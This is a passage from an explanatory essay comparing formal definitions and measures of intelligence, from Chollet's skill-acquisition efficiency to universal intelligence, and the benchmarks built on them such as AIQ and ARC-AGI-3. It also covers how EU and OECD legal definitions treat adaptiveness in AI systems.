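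Djordjevic does this in words, defining intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited energy, time and memory to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness in a range of environments. The structure may come from learning or evolution, and a group may share it, so an ant colony could qualify. This definition is very close to the LessWrong proposal, with "useful structure" in place of "complexity". To compare two systems, though, someone still has to decide how to weigh prediction against robustness.

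The best-known formal attempt instead measures the complexity of a task's solution and how much of that solution the system had to be given.

### Skill, and what it took to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on this definition, explains that skill alone isn't enough because developers can reach any level of it with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a chess program given an opening book or another month of training would win more games without being any better at learning.

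In Chollet's set-up, a system first trains on a task through a curriculum, which is a series of examples and feedback. It then produces a program for the task, and an evaluation phase scores that program, often on situations that did not come up in training. The system succeeds if the score reaches a threshold, θ.

In the formulas, *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches the threshold, *Fit* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples alone, and *Sys*₀ is the system before training. As before, *K*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* given *y* as input.

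**Generalisation difficulty** is the fraction of the solution that is still missing when one has both *Fit* and the untrained system:

$$GD = \frac{K(\mathit{Sol} \mid \mathit{Fit}, \mathit{Sys}_0)}{K(\mathit{Sol})}$$

Suppose the task is to form English plurals, and the training examples are "cat, cats" and "dog, dogs". The shortest program that fits them adds an "s". If the evaluation includes "box" and "city", that program is not enough, and the missing rules make up the generalisation difficulty. If the evaluation contains only words like "cat", there is no generalisation difficulty.

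**Priors** are the fraction of the solution that the system had before training:

$$P = \frac{K(\mathit{Sol}) - K(\mathit{Sol} \mid \mathit{Sys}_0)}{K(\mathit{Sol})}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that already knows the capitals of Europe has no head start on plurals.

**Experience** adds up the relevant information that each step of training offers the system. If *Sys*ₜ is the system at step *t* and *dₜ* is what it receives then,

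$$E = \frac{1}{K(\mathit{Sol})} \sum_t \big[\, K(\mathit{Sol} \mid \mathit{Sys}_t) - K(\mathit{Sol} \mid \mathit{Sys}_t, d_t) \,\big]$$

A lesson that only repeats what the system already knows adds nothing, but one that the system fails to take in counts again the next time because the information is still new.

Chollet divides the first quantity by the sum of the other two and averages over tasks:

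$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

Here ω is the value the evaluator places on task *T*, and *p* is the probability of curriculum *C*. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a task it never masters contributes nothing.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. Two pupils start with 40 of those bits, and the lessons contain the other 60. A pupil who found only the shortest rule that fits the examples would be 20 bits short of the solution, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.2. The quick pupil learns everything the first time through the course. The slow pupil goes through it three times, retaining nothing until the third time and then everything, and so receives 180 bits of relevant information. A third system has the entire solution built in.

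| | Quick pupil | Slow pupil | Ready-made expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Priors | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | **0.20** | **0.09** | **0** |

All three end up with the same skill. The ready-made expert scores zero because its solution is already complete, so it has nothing to generalise. Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, would rank that expert first in this environment, since it earns reward from the first cycle. Υ does favour quick learners, but it deducts nothing for earlier training, even if a company trained the agent for a year beforehand.

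This is the clearest way Chollet's definition goes beyond Υ. The definition still doesn't distinguish a learner from a lookup table that copies it, because the two contain practically the same information and Chollet's terms don't depend on how that information is organised.

### Holding priors and experience fixed

Nobody can calculate the three terms for a real system. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and even a rough estimate requires some idea of the shortest solution, which nobody has for a task like driving a car. Chollet accepts that quantifying a system's priors is impractical. He suggests controlling them instead, by stating which priors a test assumes and giving every test-taker the same few examples. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes priors as close as possible to those people are born with. An ARC score therefore measures skill under controlled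 conditions, not the value of *I*. The controls work only as far as developers respect them, because they could give a system far more relevant knowledge than the test assumes.

Chollet commented on Wang's article in 2020, and the two have similar aims. In his 2022 paper, Wang says that Chollet's definition overlaps with his own, but he considers ARC too tied to one kind of problem. ARC is entirely visual and gives a system little reason to build up perception in layers. Wang thinks it even less suitable than Bongard problems, picture puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two groups of drawings.

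"Adapt" may also mean different things in these definitions. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) accepts Chollet's view that an intelligent agent should cope with "unknown unknowns", but prefers Wang's sense of the word, in which adapting includes dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. Chollet's formula has no term for time or memory, so an agent that takes far longer to process each lesson scores as well as one that grasps it at once.

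Gurevich raises a broader doubt in a dialogue about the definition. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The other doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The second speaker seems right, since the ratio leaves out the intelligence of someone who learns slowly but comes to understand a subject deeply.

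### When does the training start?

Under Chollet's definition, the score of an expert that has stopped learning depends on what "before training" means. One example is a chess network that learned from millions of games against itself before its makers permanently ended the training. If "before training" means before the first game, the system includes the training program. With modest priors and enormous experience, it gets a low but positive score. If "before training" means today, everything the network has learned counts as a prior. It then scores zero on chess because it has nothing left to learn, and zero on every task it can't already do because it will never reach the skill threshold.

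This definition gives sensible results for people. The chess teacher who has stopped improving would score zero on chess if we measured from today, but she could still score well on Portuguese. The doctor who can't form lasting memories would score badly on any course that lasts a month, but she could score well if the task is to diagnose one patient and the curriculum is the ten minutes of conversation before the diagnosis. A language model with frozen weights could also score well if the evaluator treats a single session as the curriculum, because in-context learning then counts as learning.

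By contrast, *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) doesn't require learning. Its example is a language model that reliably gives correct answers to some kind of problem, and then has its parameters fixed and all randomness removed from its calculations. The model can't learn, but the paper still counts it as intelligent within that domain, because the definition depends on how faithfully the output matches what the problem calls for. The paper treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension, "diachronic capability", which concerns change over time.

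A model with fixed parameters and no randomness can still use what it read earlier in the same session, so the example would also require clearing the session. The proposed separation is still sensible, because knowing both how well a system performs and how efficiently it learns is more useful than knowing only one, whichever is called "intelligence".

### Putting a clock on the test

Υ cannot be calculated, and it has no term for thinking time. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to turn it into a test that an examiner could run on animals, people and machines of any ability or speed. They also wanted an "anytime" test, which the examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score, and which gives a more precise score the longer it runs.

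Hernández-Orallo and Dowe built on the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s. It asked people to continue series of letters that a computer had generated in order of increasing complexity. In an easy series such as a, d, g, j, the next letter is m. The results correlated strongly with the same people's scores on a conventional IQ test. Later work showed, however, that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that such series capture only part of intelligence. An interactive environment tests planning as well as prediction, and it needs no language. In one of their examples, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button.

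The first change from Υ is in how they measure complexity. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a version devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \{\, l(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(U, p, x) \,\}$$

Suppose one program for a string is 20 bits long and takes 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), and another is 35 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand). Kolmogorov's measure bases the string's complexity on the shorter program. Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length, which gives totals of 50 and 45, so it uses the quicker program. Levin's measure is also computable, because once some program has produced the string with a total of 50, a computer can abandon any other program when its total exceeds 50. Since time is counted in steps, the measure doesn't depend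 on the computer's speed.

The second change is in which environments they admit. The infinite range of environments in Υ works for a definition, but an examiner with an hour to spare can't afford environments that reveal nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require three things of an environment:

- It must discriminate between agents. Legg and Hutter's immensely complicated environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does would waste the examiner's time. So would Hutter's two doors after the first choice, since nothing the agent does from then on can matter.
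- It must react immediately. An environment that does nothing for its first million cycles could be informative eventually, but the test would be over.
- It must be balanced in the score that one would expect from it, so that results from different environments can reasonably go into one average.

The balance condition makes learning matter more to the score. In the earlier example, one environment gave a reward of 0.1 for every A and the other gave 0.1 for every B, with weights of 1/8 and 1/16. The agent that always chose A, and so never learned, earned 69 percent of the best possible score. Now suppose each wrong choice gives a reward of -0.1, so that an agent acting at random has an expected total of zero in both environments. The agent that always chooses A totals 1 in the first environment and -1 in the second, for a weighted score of 0.0625. The agent that switches after a failure scores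 0.175. The fixed agent's share has fallen to 36 percent, and with equal weights it would be zero.

Real time then also matters. Suppose two agents each need five actions to discover a rule, average zero until then, and earn 1 per action afterwards. One acts every second and the other every minute. In ten minutes, the first takes 600 actions and averages 0.99, while the second takes ten and averages 0.5. People often count quickness as part of intelligence, so including real time brings the measure closer to ordinary usage, but it also gives a program a better score when it runs on a faster computer.

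The full test also adapts to the examinee, much as an oral examiner moves on to harder questions after good answers. This gives a reliable score sooner and removes the need to decide in advance how much simple and complex environments should count. Complex environments count for more than they do in Υ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe four versions of the test, with and without the clock and with and without the anytime feature.

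The test gives only an approximation. It also doesn't remove the problem of the reference machine, because Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say it measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments.

The test adds a term for time but none for adaptation. An expert who has stopped learning is scored on how well their existing abilities work in unfamiliar environments. A fixed chess program would probably score about as well as random play. A person who hasn't learned anything for years could still do well, because the test would give them something new to learn.

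### Environments that matter, and the cost of success

Goertzel, who earlier defined intelligence through complex goals in complex environments, took another route in 2010. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, he dropped the idea that one weighting should suit every agent. His "pragmatic general intelligence" weights environments and goals by how much they matter in the setting where the agent will operate. His "efficient" version also divides success by the resources that it takes. If we leave out the time allowed for each goal and treat the resources as known, the measure is

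$$\Pi_{\text{eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, g} \nu(\mu)\, \gamma(g, \mu)\, \frac{V^{\pi}_{\mu, g}}{Q}$$

where ν is the weight of environment μ, γ is the weight of goal *g* in that environment, *V* is the agent's expected success and *Q* is the amount of resources that it uses.

Suppose one delivery robot is on time for 90 percent of its orders in the city and 40 percent in the countryside, while another manages 80 percent in both. A company with nine tenths of its customers in the city would score the first robot 0.85 and the second 0.80. A company with half its customers in each place would score them 0.65 and 0.80. If the first robot uses twice as much computing power as the second, and its score is halved to account for this, even the city company would prefer the second, by 0.80 to 0.425.

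Goertzel's measure improves on Υ by letting an agent's success at the tasks it is meant for dominate its score, as most people would expect. It also separates goals from environments, which Legg and Hutter combine. But it still depends on an arbitrary choice, as Υ does. Whoever supplies the weights makes that choice, and could rank almost any competent specialist first. Nobody has a list of the goals and environments that matter to a person, let alone their probabilities.

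More strangely, dividing success by resources can rank a thermostat far above a person. Suppose a thermostat achieves a tenth of the available success with one unit of computation, and a person achieves nine tenths with a million units. The thermostat's score is then about 110,000 times as high. It would be better to compare systems with the same resources, or to report success and resource use separately.

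An expert agent that has stopped learning scores very high on Goertzel's measure if the environments it knows carry most of the weight. It may even outscore an equally skilled learner, because learning uses resources. Like the anytime test, this measure adds something to Υ without making adaptation a condition of intelligence.

### Bennett's charge of subjectivity

*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines intelligence as adaptation. Bennett regards Chollet's definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's, since both rely on Kolmogorov complexity and equate simplicity with generality. He calls both definitions "highly subjective".

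His argument uses three functions. The software is *f*₁. The hardware, *f*₂, turns the software into behaviour. The environment, *f*₃, turns the behaviour into success or failure, and it includes the people who decide whether the system has served its purpose. Success therefore depends on the combination

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

and changing either the hardware or the environment can change the result while the software stays the same. If someone swapped the wires to a robot's left and right wheels, its navigation program would start driving it into walls. Bennett concludes that a claim about the intelligence of software on its own is pointless. He calls the contrary idea "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who thought that mind and body interact through the pineal gland. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have given the gland's role to a Turing machine.

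This charge is only partly fair to Υ. Legg and Hutter score a policy, which is what the whole machine does, hardware included. The rewired robot has a different policy and so may get a different score. They also put the rule that decides success into the environment, as Bennett does. The charge still applies to the choice of reference machine, and Bennett is right to cite Leike and Hutter's result that a suitable reference machine can make any agent look optimal. The charge is stronger against Chollet, whose three terms all depend on the lengths of programs, including programs that take the system itself as an input.

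Bennett's alternative treats body, environment and goals together as a task, meaning a purpose and a means of fulfilling it. System A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and others as well. Bennett considers this comparison objective because it doesn't use weights or program lengths.

It also leaves most pairs of systems without a ranking. Someone who can repair bicycles, clocks and radios is more adaptable than someone who can repair only bicycles and clocks, but neither ranks above or below someone who can repair only bicycles and pianos. A single failure is enough to prevent a ranking, so a language model that gets a long multiplication wrong would not rank above a pocket calculator. If the tasks covered success in every computable environment, Leike and Hutter's theorem suggests that there would be no rankings left, since no agent does at least as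 well as another everywhere and better somewhere. The comparison is therefore useful only for a limited set of tasks, which someone has to choose.

It isn't obvious how this counts as adaptation, because the definition compares what systems complete, not how they change. Bennett says it covers both how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs to adapt. He uses an example to connect speed with breadth. Two people watch the same three demonstrations of how to fix a table, and both can then fix it perfectly. If one of them learns more from each demonstration, that person must, other things being equal, also be able to fix something the other can't, such as a chair. In his earlier work, the better learner is the one that picks the weakest rule that fits. But "other things being equal" is a strong assumption, because the slower learner may have repaired chairs before.

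An expert who has stopped learning may therefore count as highly adaptable. A fixed system that completed every task a learner did, plus one more, would rank above the learner. Adding tasks to the list that require learning, such as "pick up an unfamiliar game from three examples", would prevent this. Bennett's standard for artificial general intelligence includes such tasks, so an expert with no capacity to learn would fail it. The standard requires a system to adapt at least as generally as human scientists, who have to plan useful experiments and balance seeking new knowledge against acting on what they already know.

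### Prediction and benefit

Chen compares six candidate definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four requirements. Only one defines it as adapting to an environment. The others define it as what IQ tests measure, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, learning efficiently, or predicting well. Chen wants a definition that gives "intelligent" the same meaning in "this AI is more intelligent than that one" and "she is more intelligent than he is".

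This makes the requirement of exactness stricter, since a term must mean the same thing for machines as for people. "Arithmetic calculations" meets this standard, but "memory" doesn't, because one can add more of it to a computer but not to a person. "Experience" seems doubtful, since a year of childhood and a trillion words of text have little in common. Chollet's formula is a reasonable answer because it counts the relevant bits in both.

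Chen finds prediction the strongest of the six, both in how much it explains and in how easy it is to test. But it doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. Two farmers may both foresee a storm, but only one brings in the harvest. Chen's own definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, therefore combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions, which Chen calls "gainability". It also distinguishes spontaneous predictions from reactive ones.

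The two abilities correspond closely to the two parts of AIXI's equation, in which the mixture ξ supplies the predictions and the maximisation chooses the action. Υ combines them, so a low score doesn't show which one is weak. Chen's definition would let an examiner distinguish a bad forecaster from a good forecaster who makes bad decisions, but the examiner would have to find out what the forecasts were, which is difficult. People can say what they expect, but a rat can't, and a chess engine may calculate nothing that corresponds to an expectation about its opponent. The examiner would also have to decide what counts as a benefit, which Legg and Hutter define using rewards.

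By Chen's definition, an expert who has stopped learning can still be highly intelligent. The doctor with the memory injury, for example, can foresee how an illness will develop and act in time. A weather model may forecast better than any person but gain nothing from its forecasts, so it would have only one of the two abilities. Neither ability requires learning unless the world changes in ways that make the old predictions wrong.

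## Whether the choice of definition matters in tests and in law

A definition of intelligence can leave open which environments count, when learning starts and where the agent ends. Test designers must settle all three before running the test. Lawmakers have a related problem, since companies need to know whether a rule covers a program that never learns after its release.

### Random programs as environments

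In 2011, Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness turned universal intelligence into a test that a computer can run, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The agents they tested were very small by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show what happens when someone has to pick a specific reference machine.

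Working out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment would have been hopeless. Legg and Veness instead wrote programs at random, as if by tossing a coin for each bit, and used each program as an environment. A particular program of length *l* comes up with a probability of 2⁻ˡ, so short programs turn up more often and the weighting takes care of itself. The score is an ordinary average over the *N* programs drawn:

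$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

where the last term is the reward that agent π collects in one trial of program *pᵢ*.

Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight commands, such as "add one to this cell" and "move one cell to the right". They added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each round the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward, which is scaled to between -100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

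They tested six kinds of agent. One acted at random. Another, Freq, ignored its observations and usually chose the action that had earned the best average reward. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures. After 100,000 rounds, MC-AIXI ranked first, followed by the three Q-learners from most to least sophisticated, then Freq, then the random agent.

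Legg and Veness had expected this order and took it as a sign that the test gives sensible results. This is modest evidence, because their expectations could have been wrong, and they acknowledged that no experiment could prove a test of intelligence correct. In shorter runs every learner scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer came first. It builds a more complex model of its environment than the others do, which takes longer to learn but eventually leads to higher scores.

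Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols in the language, which determines how many actions an agent can choose from, and reported much the same results. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, later reran the original test and got scores within 1.5 points of theirs for Freq and the Q-learners. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in the shortest runs and 4.3 points lower in the longest, but the order of the agents' best scores stayed the same. The order did change when Vadinský changed the number of symbols, possibly because the agents' settings suited the five-symbol version too closely.

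Those settings strongly affect the scores. In Vadinský's longest runs, groups of MC-AIXI agents averaged between 27 and 52 points, depending on choices such as how far ahead they planned. Vadinský concluded in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) that the test seems reliable overall but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its own settings. Leike and Hutter had to invent perverse machines to make the ranking collapse, while Vadinský did so by changing the number of buttons.

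### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests how efficiently an agent learns to play unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the design on Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to find out by playing. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the agent learned in the earlier ones.

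The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that a player would need little more than basic ideas about objects, space and movement. To check that two games differed, they compared the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This check applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity without requiring anyone to calculate the complexity itself.

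Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people completed on their first attempt. On this basis, ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the environments, but this doesn't mean a typical person would solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If *h* is the number that a roughly median successful human needed to complete a level, and *a* is the number the agent needed, the agent's score for that level is

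$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15.

Suppose that people need ten actions for each of the five levels. An agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and never finishes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, followed by two zeros, and its score for the game is

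$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625}{15} \approx 0.11$$

It has completed three fifths of the levels but scores only 11 percent. The rule heavily penalizes agents that try things at random until something works, and squaring the ratio increases the penalty. Only moves count, however, so an agent could calculate for an hour before pressing a key and lose no points, just as it could under Υ.

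Legg and Hutter could endorse most of this. ARC-AGI-3 measures success at reaching goals in a range of unfamiliar environments and, like Υ, favours quick learners. It differs from Υ mainly in that people designed the games by hand and every game has the same weight. In practice, a performance test becomes a test of learning once its environments are new enough.

### From under 1 percent to 79

Every frontier model scored below 1 percent at the launch in March, and at this level their order meant very little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25 percent. In the April version of ARC Prize's own paper, Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50 percent and Gemini second with 0.40 percent. In the meantime, ARC Prize had relaxed the human standard from the second-best player to a roughly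 median one. That change can't fully explain the new scores, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26 to 0.20 percent, and an easier standard never lowers the score for the same moves.

The scores then rose faster than almost anyone would have guessed from the launch results.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model | below 1% | |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
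| By July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported the November results for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also gives the 100 percent figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

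The two setups use different "harnesses", the software around a model that controls what it remembers from one request to the next. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had complained about the earlier arrangement in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

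A person taking the test doesn't forget the reasoning behind each move as soon as they have made it, so discarding a model's reasoning after each move is an odd handicap. But ARC Prize also had good reason to distrust help from outside the model, because the ingenuity of the people who provide it can raise the score on one game and do nothing on another. In ARC Prize's own early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on one game without a special harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke University had built using a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

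### What the scores show about frozen weights

GPT-6 Astra has the same weights with either harness, and they don't change while it plays, so it has to carry everything it learns about a game from one move to the next, as notes or preserved reasoning. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent shows how much its score depends on that memory. The agent adapts moderately well if we count only the model, but better than most people who took the test if we include the memory. ARC Prize found that the model with its memory needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels.

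This is strong evidence that a system can adapt without changing its weights. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. It had to discover the rules of a private game by acting, because it couldn't have memorised them.

Opus 5 may still have learned in training the general skill of working out such games. Developers knew the format by the time they built the later models, and under Chollet's formula, any such preparation would count as prior knowledge and lower the score. The Decoder compared Opus 5's results with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did no better there than Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although no one can tell from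 the results what data Anthropic used.

ARC Prize suspected something similar with its older puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code or mentioned the test. An agent that has practised on thousands of similar games may learn a new one quickly, which makes comparing it with untrained members of the public less fair.

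The test also doesn't measure whether learning lasts. Suppose a person and a frozen model each complete a game in 50 moves and return to it a week later. The person might now need only 30, while the model would need about 50 again if nobody had saved its notes. ARC-AGI-3 scores only the first visit, so both would get the same score.

Wang calls for dynamic testing, which measures how fast a system's ability changes. ARC-AGI-3 only partly does this, because it produces a single score, though no test-taker can get a high one without learning during the test. To satisfy Wang, an examiner would probably have to test each system a second time, or check whether the fiftieth new game takes fewer moves than the first. Even then, Wang would treat the result as one piece of evidence, since he doesn't think any single test can settle how intelligent a system is.

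### Ten abilities, one of them learning

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed, and each is worth 10 of the 100 points.

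GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57. Of the 30-point difference, 7 points came from reasoning about new problems and 6 each from mathematics and hearing. None came from long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, because both models scored zero on it. To test this ability, an examiner might introduce someone and ask for their name the next day, or ask how a story the system read the day before ended. GPT-5 also scored zero on "adaptation", a one-point item that requires inferring a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

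Learning therefore separates the two models much less than breadth does. A system could score 90 percent without being able to remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this condition to amnesia and recommend publishing the whole profile, because the total score can hide a failure that cripples the system.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a geometric average, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so that a strength no longer makes up for a weakness. For example, GPT-5's four working-memory scores are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but the paper's geometric average is 1.9. A strict geometric average over all ten abilities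 would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, which would hide 30 points of progress. Choosing how to weight abilities raises the same problem as choosing how to weight environments in Υ.

These scores describe models that are now several generations old. The zero for adaptation is the most outdated, since ARC-AGI-3 largely requires working out hidden rules from feedback. The zero for memory storage is harder to update, because it depends on what counts as storage. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and searchable records as workarounds that hide a missing ability, and suggest that real long-term memory might continually adjust a model's weights. But their test items concern behaviour, so a frozen model that saves a note with the person's name and rereads it the next day gives the right answer. By Legg and Hutter's standard that is enough, as long as the notes count as part of the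 agent. It would be fair to test whether such notes still work over months of varied experience, but a single question about a name doesn't do that.

### Levels of performance

Legg has moved away from a single number. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately for performance and generality. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper classes AlphaZero as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "Emerging", the lowest level for an AI. Separate ratings avoid the awkward result that Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a program that can continue a row of zeros.

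Morris and her co-authors wanted to judge systems by what they can do, whatever processes they use. They still counted learning new skills as a task, and considered it a prerequisite for generality. Legg and Hutter left "adapt" out of their definition for a similar reason, but here the requirement is explicit. A chess network that no longer trains keeps its superhuman rating for chess, and its inability to learn counts against it only when someone judges its generality. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, object that the framework doesn't specify which tasks should count or how to sample them, so two examiners could apply the same levels and disagree.

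### When the rankings differ

No published study appears to have given the same group of language models both a broad battery like Hendrycks and colleagues' and a learning test like ARC-AGI-3. The closest comparison is the older AIQ test, which ran the same agents for different lengths of time. Long runs mostly measure the level an agent eventually reaches, while short runs measure how quickly it learns. MC-AIXI came first only in the long runs, but the simpler agents ranked in the same order in both.

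Newer learning methods give a similar result. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared Q-learning with two methods that adjust a neural network's policy directly. All three reached comparable scores with enough training, but their scores were far apart when training was short. Someone who judged them by final performance would rate them roughly equal, while Wang or Chollet would rate one clearly above the others.

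For language models, the evidence has to be pieced together, but it mostly suggests that tests agree on how to rank frontier models. ASCII.jp's Japanese report *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* includes results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical skills such as software development. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3 percent. On ARC-AGI-3's official setups, they scored 62.7 and 7.8 percent. Both tests rank Astra first, but its lead is much larger on ARC-AGI-3.

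A specialist can outscore more general systems on a test that suits it. StochasticGoose, a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture on the screen, won a 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3. It scored 12.58 percent on hidden games, while the frontier models at the 2026 launch scored below 1 percent. Any of those models would have easily beaten it on a test of history, reading or mathematics, because it can only choose moves in a game. The comparison is rough, since the preview had only three hidden games and the launch used a larger and harder set. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes the winning method as an informed kind of search, so the result reflects what the early test rewarded as much as which system learns better.

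In early 2026, language models scored over 90 percent in many subjects of a standard knowledge exam but under 20 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the static puzzle test that came before ARC-AGI-3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cited this gap when it called knowledge and the ability to handle new problems "orthogonal challenges", a common view at the time. Within months, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The two abilities may still be distinct, but the earlier gap was poor evidence that the scores would stay far apart. Among frontier models, the choice between defining intelligence by performance and defining it by learning currently affects how far the best models lead more than how they rank. The choice matters much more for specialist systems and for systems that learn slowly.

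### Adaptation in legal definitions

Legal texts define AI systems rather than intelligence, so a spam filter can legally be an AI system even if nobody considers it intelligent. The drafters needed to identify products that might require special rules, and several of them considered using adaptation as a criterion. The chess network whose makers permanently ended its training is a useful case because it learned a great deal before its release but learns nothing afterwards.

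The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition adds that the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's introductory notes describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The word "may" makes this capacity optional, as the European Commission confirmed in guidelines from February 2025. The chess network infers its moves from the position on the board, so it is an AI system under the Act even though it can no longer learn.

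The wording is close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, which revised its own definition in November 2023. According to the OECD, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD therefore treats adaptation as a matter of degree, while the EU treats it as optional. A system at the bottom of the OECD's range still counts, so the chess network, which is fixed, qualifies under both definitions.

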